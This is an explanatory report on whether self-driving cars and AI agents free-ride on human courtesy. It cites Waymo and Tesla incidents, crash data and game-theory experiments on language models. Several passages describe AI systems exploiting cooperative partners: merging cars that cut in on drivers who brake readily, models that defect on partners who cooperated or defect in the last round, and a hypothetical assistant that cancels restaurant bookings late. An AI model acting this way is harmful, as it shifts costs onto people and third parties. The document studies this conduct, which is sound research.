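A car that becomes more assertive is not necessarily exploiting anyone, because it may have been yielding more than its share. If it used to yield every time, it would have to go first in half of its encounters to reach an even share. Nobody can tell from the anecdotes whether Waymo's cars now yield more or less than their share.

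#### How much of this did the cars learn?

Waymo chose the general driving style, since Ludwick said what the company was aiming for and why. It is less clear how each manoeuvre came about, because Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking and did not explain how Waymo made the change. Engineers could have raised the penalty for waiting, trained the software on bolder examples or written a rule about stopped trucks.

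A rule about stopped trucks would affect only encounters with stopped trucks, while a higher penalty for waiting would affect every encounter. A learning system could reduce that penalty by finding the drivers who brake most readily, as the simulated merging cars did. The car would then have learned which drivers to be assertive with, although the company had chosen only to make it more assertive in general. Bindley's article contains no evidence that this happened at Waymo.

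### What happened to Waymo in 2026

Waymo's problems in 2026 came from cars that blocked the road as well as cars that kept driving. On July 4, Waymos blocked traffic in San Francisco and left some drivers stuck for more than three hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It also reports that Waymo recalled 3,900 cars over their behaviour in construction zones.

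On November 6, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared from the road. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo edging toward an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitating. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane.

Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department cited this incident and another in which three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo told Paoletto that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. Waymo also restricted its freeway service elsewhere. On November 20 it issued another recall, a software update that covers closed freeway lanes and intersections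 where a person directs traffic by hand.

There is little evidence that the freeway ban resulted from assertive driving. The department's stated concern was that the cars repeatedly entered construction zones, which could have happened because they misread cones and signs. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, gives a similar explanation for the police incident, saying the software couldn't interpret an unfamiliar situation. He says he was also confused the first time he met a rolling police block, but he slowed down and stayed behind it.

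Still, the incident shows why edging forward is an unreliable way to find out what other people will do. Many drivers will brake for a car that noses into a gap, but an officer who is deliberately blocking the road will not, and a driver who usually gives way may have a good reason to refuse. Hogan argues more broadly that driving is a social activity, in which people wave each other ahead and work out who goes first when the signals fail.

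The July blockage delayed drivers because they couldn't get past, not because they had given way to anyone. The three hours lost were far more than the second or two at stake in a merge, but a record of how often Waymos push in wouldn't include them.

### Tesla lets the driver choose

Tesla leaves part of the decision to the person in the car. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the person behind the wheel must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of its Model S manual, lists five speed profiles:

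- Sloth, the default, drives under the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes.
- Standard drives at normal speed and follows the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster still, with even more lane changes.

None of these definitions mentions letting another car in, but they affect how often the car needs space from other drivers, because every lane change in dense traffic uses a gap that somebody has left or has to open. Under these definitions, a car in Mad Max could make all its lane changes into natural gaps and inconvenience nobody, or make half of them by getting other drivers to brake.

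Tesla's earlier profiles were called Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs reported that the profiles controlled following distance as well as lane changes, and that Average and Assertive allowed illegal rolling stops. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled the affected cars to remove the rolling stops.

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a wider investigation into reports that Teslas broke traffic laws while Full Self-Driving was engaged. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Later that month, the agency asked Tesla about its Mad Max driving mode after drivers reported on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. Carrier Management (2025) quotes NHTSA as saying that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying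 traffic law.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, mentions 62 complaints, 14 reports from companies and 4 media reports about cars going through red lights, entering lanes for oncoming traffic, or going straight from a turn-only lane. In January 2026 Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA gave it until February 23 to answer some of the questions.

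In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

All these inquiries concern possible breaches of traffic law. NHTSA would have no reason to investigate a car that signals, keeps to the speed limit and squeezes into every gap a nervous driver leaves, even if that car takes far more courtesy than it returns.

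Selectable profiles also divide responsibility for this. The owner decides that the car should change lanes often, Tesla decides what the setting does, and the trained software picks each gap. If cars using the Mad Max profile turned out to cut in mainly on drivers who brake early, the owner wouldn't have asked for that, and Tesla might not have intended it.

### Robots that need bystanders

Small robots on pavements depend on other people even more openly. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti filmed delivery robots among people going about their day. Most people hardly reacted to the robots, but the researchers concluded that they in effect "granted passage" to them by making small adjustments. A robot that crosses a busy pavement without incident may owe this partly to its navigation software and partly to pedestrians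 who stepped aside.

Delivery robots sometimes need physical help as well as space. *With a Little Help of Humans* (2022), a study by Anna Dobrosovestnova, Isabel Schwaninger and Astrid Weiss, describes passers-by in Estonia who helped to free robots stuck in snow. Nobody had hired these people or asked them in advance.

*The Autonomous City Explorer* (Bauer, Klasing and colleagues, 2009) describes a research robot designed to depend on strangers. The robot travelled 1.5 kilometres through Munich, from the technical university to Marienplatz, without a map or GPS, by asking pedestrians for directions.

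Whether any of this is exploitation depends on how much courtesy people already show others and on what they get in return. Stepping aside takes a pedestrian almost no effort, and people also do it for prams and suitcases. A robot can reciprocate by stopping at a narrow point to let someone pass. It can't do the same for someone who pushes it out of a snowdrift, so anything given in return has to come from the company, perhaps by sending its own staff when a robot gets stuck. A company would be free-riding if it planned its winter service around free help from passers-by, but not if a robot got stuck once in an unexpected snowfall and needed help.

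These studies also show why it matters who records an encounter. In the delivery company's log, a trip on which ten people stepped aside may look the same as one along an empty pavement, because the help is visible only to someone watching the people.

### Why crash rates don't answer the question

Driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles, and the human drivers had 4.06. The comparison leaves out freeways.

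Companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, the answer was yes for only about 22% of the 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles, even counting doubtful cases. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. The judgement is subjective, but the difference from human drivers is large. Waymo's crash rate was between 25% and 40% of the human rate (95% confidence interval).

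The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes.

The study can't show whether the assertive style is safe, because its data stop at the end of 2024 and the behaviour that Bindley dated came later. A more recent article, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Driverless Waymos probably covered more than 100 million miles in that period. In one of the crashes, an SUV driver entering a freeway tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck in the next lane.

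Even perfect and current crash data would say little about courtesy. When one side goes and the other yields, there is no crash, whichever of them yielded. Suppose two cars each have 10,000 contested encounters and one crash (these numbers are invented):

| | Car goes first | Car yields | Both go and crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that takes turns | 5,000 | 4,999 | 1 |
| Car that pushes in | 9,000 | 999 | 1 |

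Their crash rates are identical. The second car could even have the better record, if people came to recognise it and braked early.

Crashes are also very rare compared with encounters in which a car contests space with someone. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a Waymo has one crash about every 780,000 miles. If it contests space just once a mile, it has about 780,000 such encounters for every crash, and the crash figures leave out nearly all of them.

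The breakdown by type of crash doesn't show whether Waymos are the ones giving way. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. But a car can be hit from behind because it braked to let someone in, because it braked for no good reason, or because the driver behind was looking at a phone. If a car brakes to yield to a pedestrian and the car behind hits it, Teoh and colleagues don't record a pedestrian as involved, since nobody touched the pedestrian. That is a sensible way to count crashes, but it omits the detail most relevant here, that the car was yielding.

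### What would answer it

To find out whether a self-driving car exploits courtesy, researchers would need to count encounters that end without a crash. Researchers without access to a company's logs could film busy junctions and merges, and compare self-driving cars with human drivers. If people make room for a self-driving car as often as they do for each other, but the car makes room for them less often, it is contributing less than its share of courtesy.

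Researchers have to match the encounters they compare, or the comparison will mislead. An AV might give way exactly as often as the unprompted drivers in Brisbane, 4% of the time on clear roads and 56% in slow traffic. If three-quarters of its encounters were on clear roads, it would give way 17% of the time overall. Human drivers who gave way at the same rates but had half their encounters on clear roads would do so 30% of the time. The AV would seem less courteous only because it drove at quieter hours. Researchers would also need to match who had priority, who arrived first and how large the gap was.

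A fairly small study could test this. If human drivers let someone in 56% of the time in slow traffic and an AV did so 40% of the time, about 150 matched encounters with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A real study would need more because encounters at one junction are not fully independent, but it would still be much smaller than the crash comparison, which needed 50 million miles of driving.

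The timing of the other driver's braking would help to show whether they chose to let the AV in or were forced to. A driver who starts to slow before the AV crosses the lane line may be offering a gap, while one who starts afterwards is probably reacting to an AV that has already moved in.

Counting who yields, however, treats all yielding as equally useful. The car that stopped for the family in the Copenhagen study would get credit for giving way, although it only wasted their time. A second measure is therefore the delay that the car causes others, compared with a typical human driver in its place. This should include people further back. In the earlier merging example, letting one car in delayed the driver behind it by 1.2 seconds. Ten drivers in the queue would lose 12 seconds in total, which is more than the merging car saves if it would otherwise have found a natural gap 5 seconds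 later. Waymo's complaint about passive cars could be tested this way.

Third, researchers could measure whether the AV treats compliant drivers worse. They could sort drivers by their behavior just before the encounter, such as easing off or closing the gap, and check whether the AV cuts in more often on those who eased off and leaves them less space. Human drivers also prefer to merge in front of someone who seems willing, so this would be evidence of exploitation only if the AV did it more than people do. Stronger evidence would be the AV skipping its own turn to yield and taking a second turn from a driver who had already given way, for example where two queues merge slowly over several car lengths.

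Software updates offer a good opportunity to study all of this. When a company changes the driving style of a whole fleet, researchers can compare the same junctions before and after, using human drivers there to account for changes in traffic. If Waymo kept suitable recordings from before and after its own change, it could make that comparison now.

The main public figures can't replace such measurements because they cover only crashes. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists than human benchmarks. NHTSA's national database consists of crash reports, so it leaves out cases where a driver brakes hard to let a robotaxi in and nobody is hit. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, so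 outsiders can't work out how often other companies' cars crash, let alone how often they give way.

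## Do AI agents outside traffic free-ride on cooperative partners?

Some AI agents free-ride on cooperative partners, depending on the model, its instructions and whether the players will meet again. The simulated merging cars learned to take advantage of other drivers' willingness to brake because their reward counted only their own trip. Researchers look for similar behaviour in other AI agents by having them play games with fixed payoffs, where the partner is another AI agent, a script or a person. Only games with people directly test whether AI agents exploit humans, and there are few such experiments.

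### The public goods game

Four players each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The organiser doubles the pool and shares it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. If a player contributes *g* tokens and the whole group contributes *G*, that player ends up with 10 − *g* + 2*G*/4. These are the results when each player contributes everything or nothing:

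| Number of contributors | Pool after doubling | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 20 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 |

Each contributed token is doubled and split equally among the four players, so the contributor gets back half a token. Contributing all 10 tokens therefore leaves a player 5 tokens worse off, whatever the others do. If the other three contribute everything, a player gets 25 by keeping the tokens and 20 by contributing them. If nobody else contributes, the player gets 10 by keeping them and 5 by contributing. A selfish player contributes nothing, so four selfish players get 10 each, when they would have had 20 each if all had contributed.

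The prisoner's dilemma is a similar game for two players. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, whereas in the chicken game a driver does better to yield if the other driver won't.

Defection alone is weak evidence of exploitation, since a player may defect only to avoid giving and getting nothing back. A player's response to a partner who has already cooperated is more informative.

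### Language models playing one another

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave this four-player game to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all of them or none. In the single-round version the other players were imaginary. The prompt mentioned three other participants, and the model made one choice. Li and Shirado ran this 100 times per model, comparing ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering:

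| Ordinary model | Times it contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Times it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, though the difference was small for Claude. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, so differences in training can't fully explain why o1 contributed less than GPT-4o.

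GPT-4o and o1 also played ten rounds together in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and taking a share of what GPT-4o contributed. This free-riding weakened over the rounds as GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. The more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740.

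In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer game, in which seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions grew by 60% before the group shared them. Agents could choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompt gave the rules but no goal.

Agents running o1-mini contributed a quarter of their tokens or less 69% of the time. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B never contributed so little, and gave 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. Reasoning did not always lead to free-riding here either, since the reasoning model o3-mini, on its medium setting, gave a steady 11 tokens and never gave as little as a quarter of its tokens. Because o1-mini was playing against copies of itself, its low contributions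 were partly mutual, and keeping tokens while everyone else does the same isn't exploitation.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones against each other in *CoopEval* and found that reasoning no longer determined whether a model cooperated. In single-round dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with or without reasoning. But the prompt told every model to maximise its own points, which makes defection the right answer. The result shows that these models can find the selfish move and will make it under that instruction, but not what they would do without it.

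GPT-4o, which Tewolde and colleagues also tested, behaved very differently depending on the set-up. It contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game but free-rode about 80% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' game. The temptation to free-ride was the same, because each contributed point returned half a point to its contributor in both games. But Tewolde and colleagues gave GPT-4o a selfish goal and had it reason before choosing, and either could explain the difference.

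The researchers then changed the games so that even a selfish player could gain by cooperating. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 in the original games. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts that rewarded cooperation. When partners changed every round but could see each other's past choices, it reached only 0.23 to 0.32. In those games, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. That is a bad sign for encounters between strangers, where human cooperation depends partly on rewarding people who have helped others.

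Two studies from October 2026 found much more cooperation. In a five-round prisoner's dilemma in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 cooperated 95% of the time. After the researchers added agents disposed to defect, the rate fell to 83%, but this figure includes the added agents' own defections. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several small open models with people, who cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners were shuffled. Most of the models cooperated more than people did. One, Qwen, cooperated in every round, so it never free-rode on its partners, though they could easily free-ride on it.

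### Simple learners and people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, including the theory of these games. Q-learning agents learn only from the payoffs they receive, so they are more like the merging cars. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from Düsseldorf, compares Q-learning agents with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

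Each agent remembers what both players did in the last round. For each of the four possible outcomes, it keeps an estimate of the long-run value of cooperating next and another for defecting. After each round it updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The factor δ sets how much future payoffs count, and in the human version it is the probability that the game continues for another round. Each player got 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the partner got 12. Kasberger and colleagues varied δ and the reward for mutual cooperation, which gave twelve versions of the game.

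With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest when δ was 0.75 and mutual cooperation paid 40, with people cooperating 59.6% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%. When δ was 0.9 and mutual cooperation paid 48, the figures were 89% and 66%. Algorithms that explored more during training cooperated slightly more than people in the two versions most favourable to cooperation, but less in most others.

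People and algorithms also punished defection differently. The last column of this table follows from each strategy's rules, because Kasberger and colleagues did not pair the trained algorithms with a partner who always cooperates.

| Strategy | Who mainly used it | Response to a partner's defection | Against a partner who always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | People, some algorithms | Defects until the partner cooperates again | Cooperates |
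| Grim trigger | People | Defects for good | Cooperates |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Algorithms | Defects, then cooperates again once both have defected | Cooperates, but keeps defecting if it ever defects by accident |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | Algorithms | Defects, then cooperates again once both have defected | Defects every time after the first round |

Win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If each earns 48 from mutual cooperation, they average only 36.5 per round. Against a partner that always cooperates, the same strategy defects every round, earning 50 and leaving the partner with 12. So an agent can learn a rule that would exploit an unconditional cooperator even if it has never played against one.

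That result depends on fixed pairs. When Kasberger and colleagues trained ten algorithms together and changed the pairs between games, as they did for people, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% in all but the two most favourable versions. Learners that change partners may cooperate more if they can see one another's reputations. In simulations from *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), Q-learning agents could learn to help strangers under suitable rules for assigning reputations. When helping brought only small benefits, though, some of the agents had to be cooperative from the start.

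Kasberger and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms often fail to cooperate with each other where people succeed. They never had an algorithm play a person, so their results don't show that the algorithms take advantage of people.

### Playing against a script

A scripted partner behaves in a known way, so researchers can see what an agent does with someone who keeps cooperating. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, with scripts that included tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. The prompt gave the rules, the full history and the number of rounds. These are the cooperation rates of three models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma:

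| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

GPT-5 Nano comes closest to a plain free-rider. It almost never reciprocated when its partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 usually reciprocated, and it stopped cooperating with partners who defected, so it would also be hard to exploit.

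Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds until the ninth and then always defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Under the earlier payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperative partner in the last round gains 2 points, and the partner loses 3. Each encounter between drivers who are strangers is in effect a last round, so an agent that cooperated only for fear of retaliation would have little reason to be courteous to other drivers.

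The comparison between models is rough because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against scripts, once per script in each game, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. The rates also pool all opponents, so they don't isolate how the models treated the partner who always cooperates.

Some newer models cooperated less than older ones, while others cooperated more. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

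### Playing real people

The most informative experiment with people found little sign that the AI exploited them. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 180 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 in a laboratory. They played for money and knew that their partner was an AI. Another 54 people played against each other. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Some of those facing the AI could chat with it before each round, some only before each game, and some not at all.

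GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games, with or without chat. It rarely defected first, and its play mostly resembled tit-for-tat. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first, and GPT-5.2 then punished the defection for longer than people did.

The same model defected almost every time in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games. The payoffs help explain the difference. In the laboratory game, a player who defected against a cooperative partner got 37 points instead of 30, a gain of 7. But if the partner then defected for good, the player would get 17 points instead of 30 in each later round. With an average of four rounds left, the player would lose 52 points. A purely selfish player would therefore also cooperate with anyone likely to retaliate.

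Some people might not have retaliated if the AI had defected. Among those who could chat before every round, the strategy that best described 40% was to cooperate whatever the AI did, though this estimate is uncertain because there were few defections to show how they would have reacted. GPT-5.2 could have gained 7 points a round by defecting against anyone who would have tolerated it, and it seldom tried. But it started each game with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not learn from them how much people would tolerate.

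Other evidence from games with people is thin. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study by Jiang, Wang and Hui that found broadly cooperative play between people and language models over a fixed number of rounds. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), however, reports that people sustained more cooperation in the long run, while models often made "exploitative adjustments" for short-term gain. Only ten people took part in that study, too few to support a general conclusion.

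Much of this research is designed to study how people treat AI partners, so it often leaves out the conditions in which an AI would be most likely to free-ride. A stronger test would pair an AI agent with many people, let it remember how they responded, and tell it when it reached the last round. Researchers could then see whether it defected more often against the people who had been most forgiving.

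### From stated games to ordinary tasks

A prompt that lists the payoffs makes the selfish option easy to find, whereas the norms in everyday tasks are usually unstated. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to arrange dinner, and it reserves tables at three restaurants and cancels two at the last minute. The user gets a choice of restaurants, but two of them lose a booking. The assistant might do this without considering that it was free-riding. Another assistant might defect in a stated game but cancel promptly here, because it treats the booking as a matter of manners rather than a puzzle with a correct answer.

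Some evidence suggests that behaviour in games carries over to other settings. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links how open models play such games to how well teams of them perform on scientific tasks. However, those teams included no people, and teammates share a goal, unlike the assistant and the restaurants.

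Other results suggest that a model's conduct may not carry over from one game to another. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, but in Affonso's tests it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently from one experiment to the next, so a single cooperation score is a poor guide to how a model will treat people in a real task.

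Training for helpfulness probably makes free-riding less likely by default. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of their answers. Li and Shirado suggest that this favours cooperative responses, which would explain why GPT-4o gave so readily when it answered without reasoning first. They suspect that reasoning methods make models less cooperative because the methods partly derive from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Both explanations are speculative, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 93 times out of 100 with extended thinking, so a model can reason and still cooperate.

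A helpful assistant also works for someone in particular, usually its user. The restaurant, the other bidder or the person waiting for the same appointment is a third party. If the user asks for the best possible deal, being helpful may mean taking as much as the third party will give. This is close to what Tewolde and colleagues told their models to do, which was to maximise points. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same booking task with and without an instruction to put the user first, and counting how often it releases tables it doesn't need.

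## Do people cooperate less with machines than with other people?

In most laboratory games that compare the two, people cooperate less with a machine than with another person, even when they expect both to cooperate equally often. Researchers call this algorithm exploitation. The gap is largest when a person knows that the machine has cooperated. It is smaller in Japan than in the United States, and it did not appear in groups where nobody could see who had contributed what.

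### Nine experiments on cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested two reasons why people might cooperate less with machines. People might distrust machines and hold back to protect themselves, or they might trust a machine to cooperate and take advantage of it.

The researchers ran nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game, once, for small sums of money, and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI. In eight experiments, participants also predicted what the partner would do. The AI was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

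The first experiment used a trust game. The first player could end the game, which gave both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. Each point was worth 2 cents, so a second player earned 60 cents more by taking the 100 points.

In the next three games, both players chose at the same time. These are the payoffs, with the participant's points first and the partner's second:

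| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only the participant cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70, 70 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 30, 30 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 100, 20 | 20, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 100, 100 | 50, 0 | 0, 50 | 50, 50 |

In the stag hunt, unlike the other two games, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too.

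| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The differences in cooperation were statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma, in chicken and among second players in the trust game, but none of the differences in expectations was significant.

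The trust result is much stronger than the others because its 41-point gap is far too large to be chance. The 13-point gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both gaps would fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

The researchers then repeated two of the games with another 636 people and different descriptions of the AI. Second players in the trust game again exploited the AI. In chicken, people cooperated more than before and the effect weakened, possibly in part because the pandemic had made them more cautious and cooperative.

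### Why the results point to exploitation

People did not expect less cooperation from the AI than from a human, so distrust does not explain why they cooperated less with it. The gap remained among people who expected their partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of these people cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. In chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

Second players in the trust game chose knowing that their partner had already taken a risk on them, so they didn't have to guess what the partner would do or protect themselves against it.

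Chicken provides a further check, because distrust should make people yield more in that game. If *p* is again the probability that the other side yields, yielding earns 20 + 50*p* on average and going first earns 100*p*, so going first is better only if *p* is above 0.4. Someone who suspected that the AI wouldn't yield would have a lower *p* and more reason to yield. But participants yielded to the AI less often than to a human.

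In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earned 30 points (60 cents) more than cooperating, whatever the partner did. Fewer people were willing to give up that money for an AI than for another person.

People might also enjoy beating a machine. The stag hunt tests this, because a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. If people mainly wanted to win, they should have defected against the AI much more often than against a human. The difference was small and not statistically significant.

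The first player in the trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, since cooperating earns 70 instead of 30 if the second player shares. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game of reciprocity, which 326 people played. The first player hands the decision to the second, who can end the game or hand the decision back. Handing it back is a kindness, because the second player gains nothing by it and could lose everything. If the second player hands it back, the first player either takes $1 and leaves $1 for the second, or takes $2 and leaves nothing.

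Among people whose partner had been kind in this way, 43% of the 49 with a human partner shared, compared with 22% of the 51 with an AI partner. Because the groups are small, the true gap could be from about 3 to 39 percentage points, but it is in the same direction as the others.

The AI in these experiments did not learn, but at these rates an agent trained on its own earnings would stop cooperating with people. In the trust game, a first player who cooperates with a human second player can expect 0.75 × 70, or about 53 points, if the second player believes the partner is human. An AI can expect only 0.34 × 70, or about 24 points, which is less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. Karpus and colleagues also warn that AI agents could learn to stop cooperating, and say that people would then be at fault.

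### Guilt, and a comparison with Japan

In the reciprocity game, people who took everything reported feeling significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI. This could explain much of the gap in cooperation, since guilt is one of the few penalties for selfishness when people play anonymously and only once.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may not mind being better off than a machine, or may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice they should return. A human who cooperates has presumably weighed their own interests against someone else's, whereas people may think a machine just does what its developers built it to do. The results don't fit ordinary bias against outsiders, because earlier research found that people cooperate less with outsiders mainly when they expect less cooperation from them.

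Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the 2021 study:

| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
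| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The Japanese participants treated the two kinds of partner much more alike, though this isn't enough to conclude that people in Japan don't exploit machines. The 10-point gap in the trust game was not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed across the two games.

There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the United States. The difference was statistically significant in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

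Guilt followed the same pattern. Participants rated it from 0 to 6 after learning the result. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, and those who had exploited an AI averaged 0.7. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human.

The American figures may understate the difference in guilt. About two-thirds of American second players exploited the AI in the trust game, but only a quarter exploited a human. The group that exploited the AI probably included more people who would normally feel bad about taking advantage of someone, yet its average guilt was lower.

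This doesn't prove that guilt restrains people. Participants rated their feelings after choosing, so some may have played down their guilt to justify their choices. Japan and the United States also differ in many ways besides how people feel about machines. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues mention research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions, but they treat this as a speculative explanation for the difference between the countries.

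### Equal cooperation can hide exploitation

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play one-off prisoner's dilemmas. A label described each partner as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants also said what they expected their partner to do.

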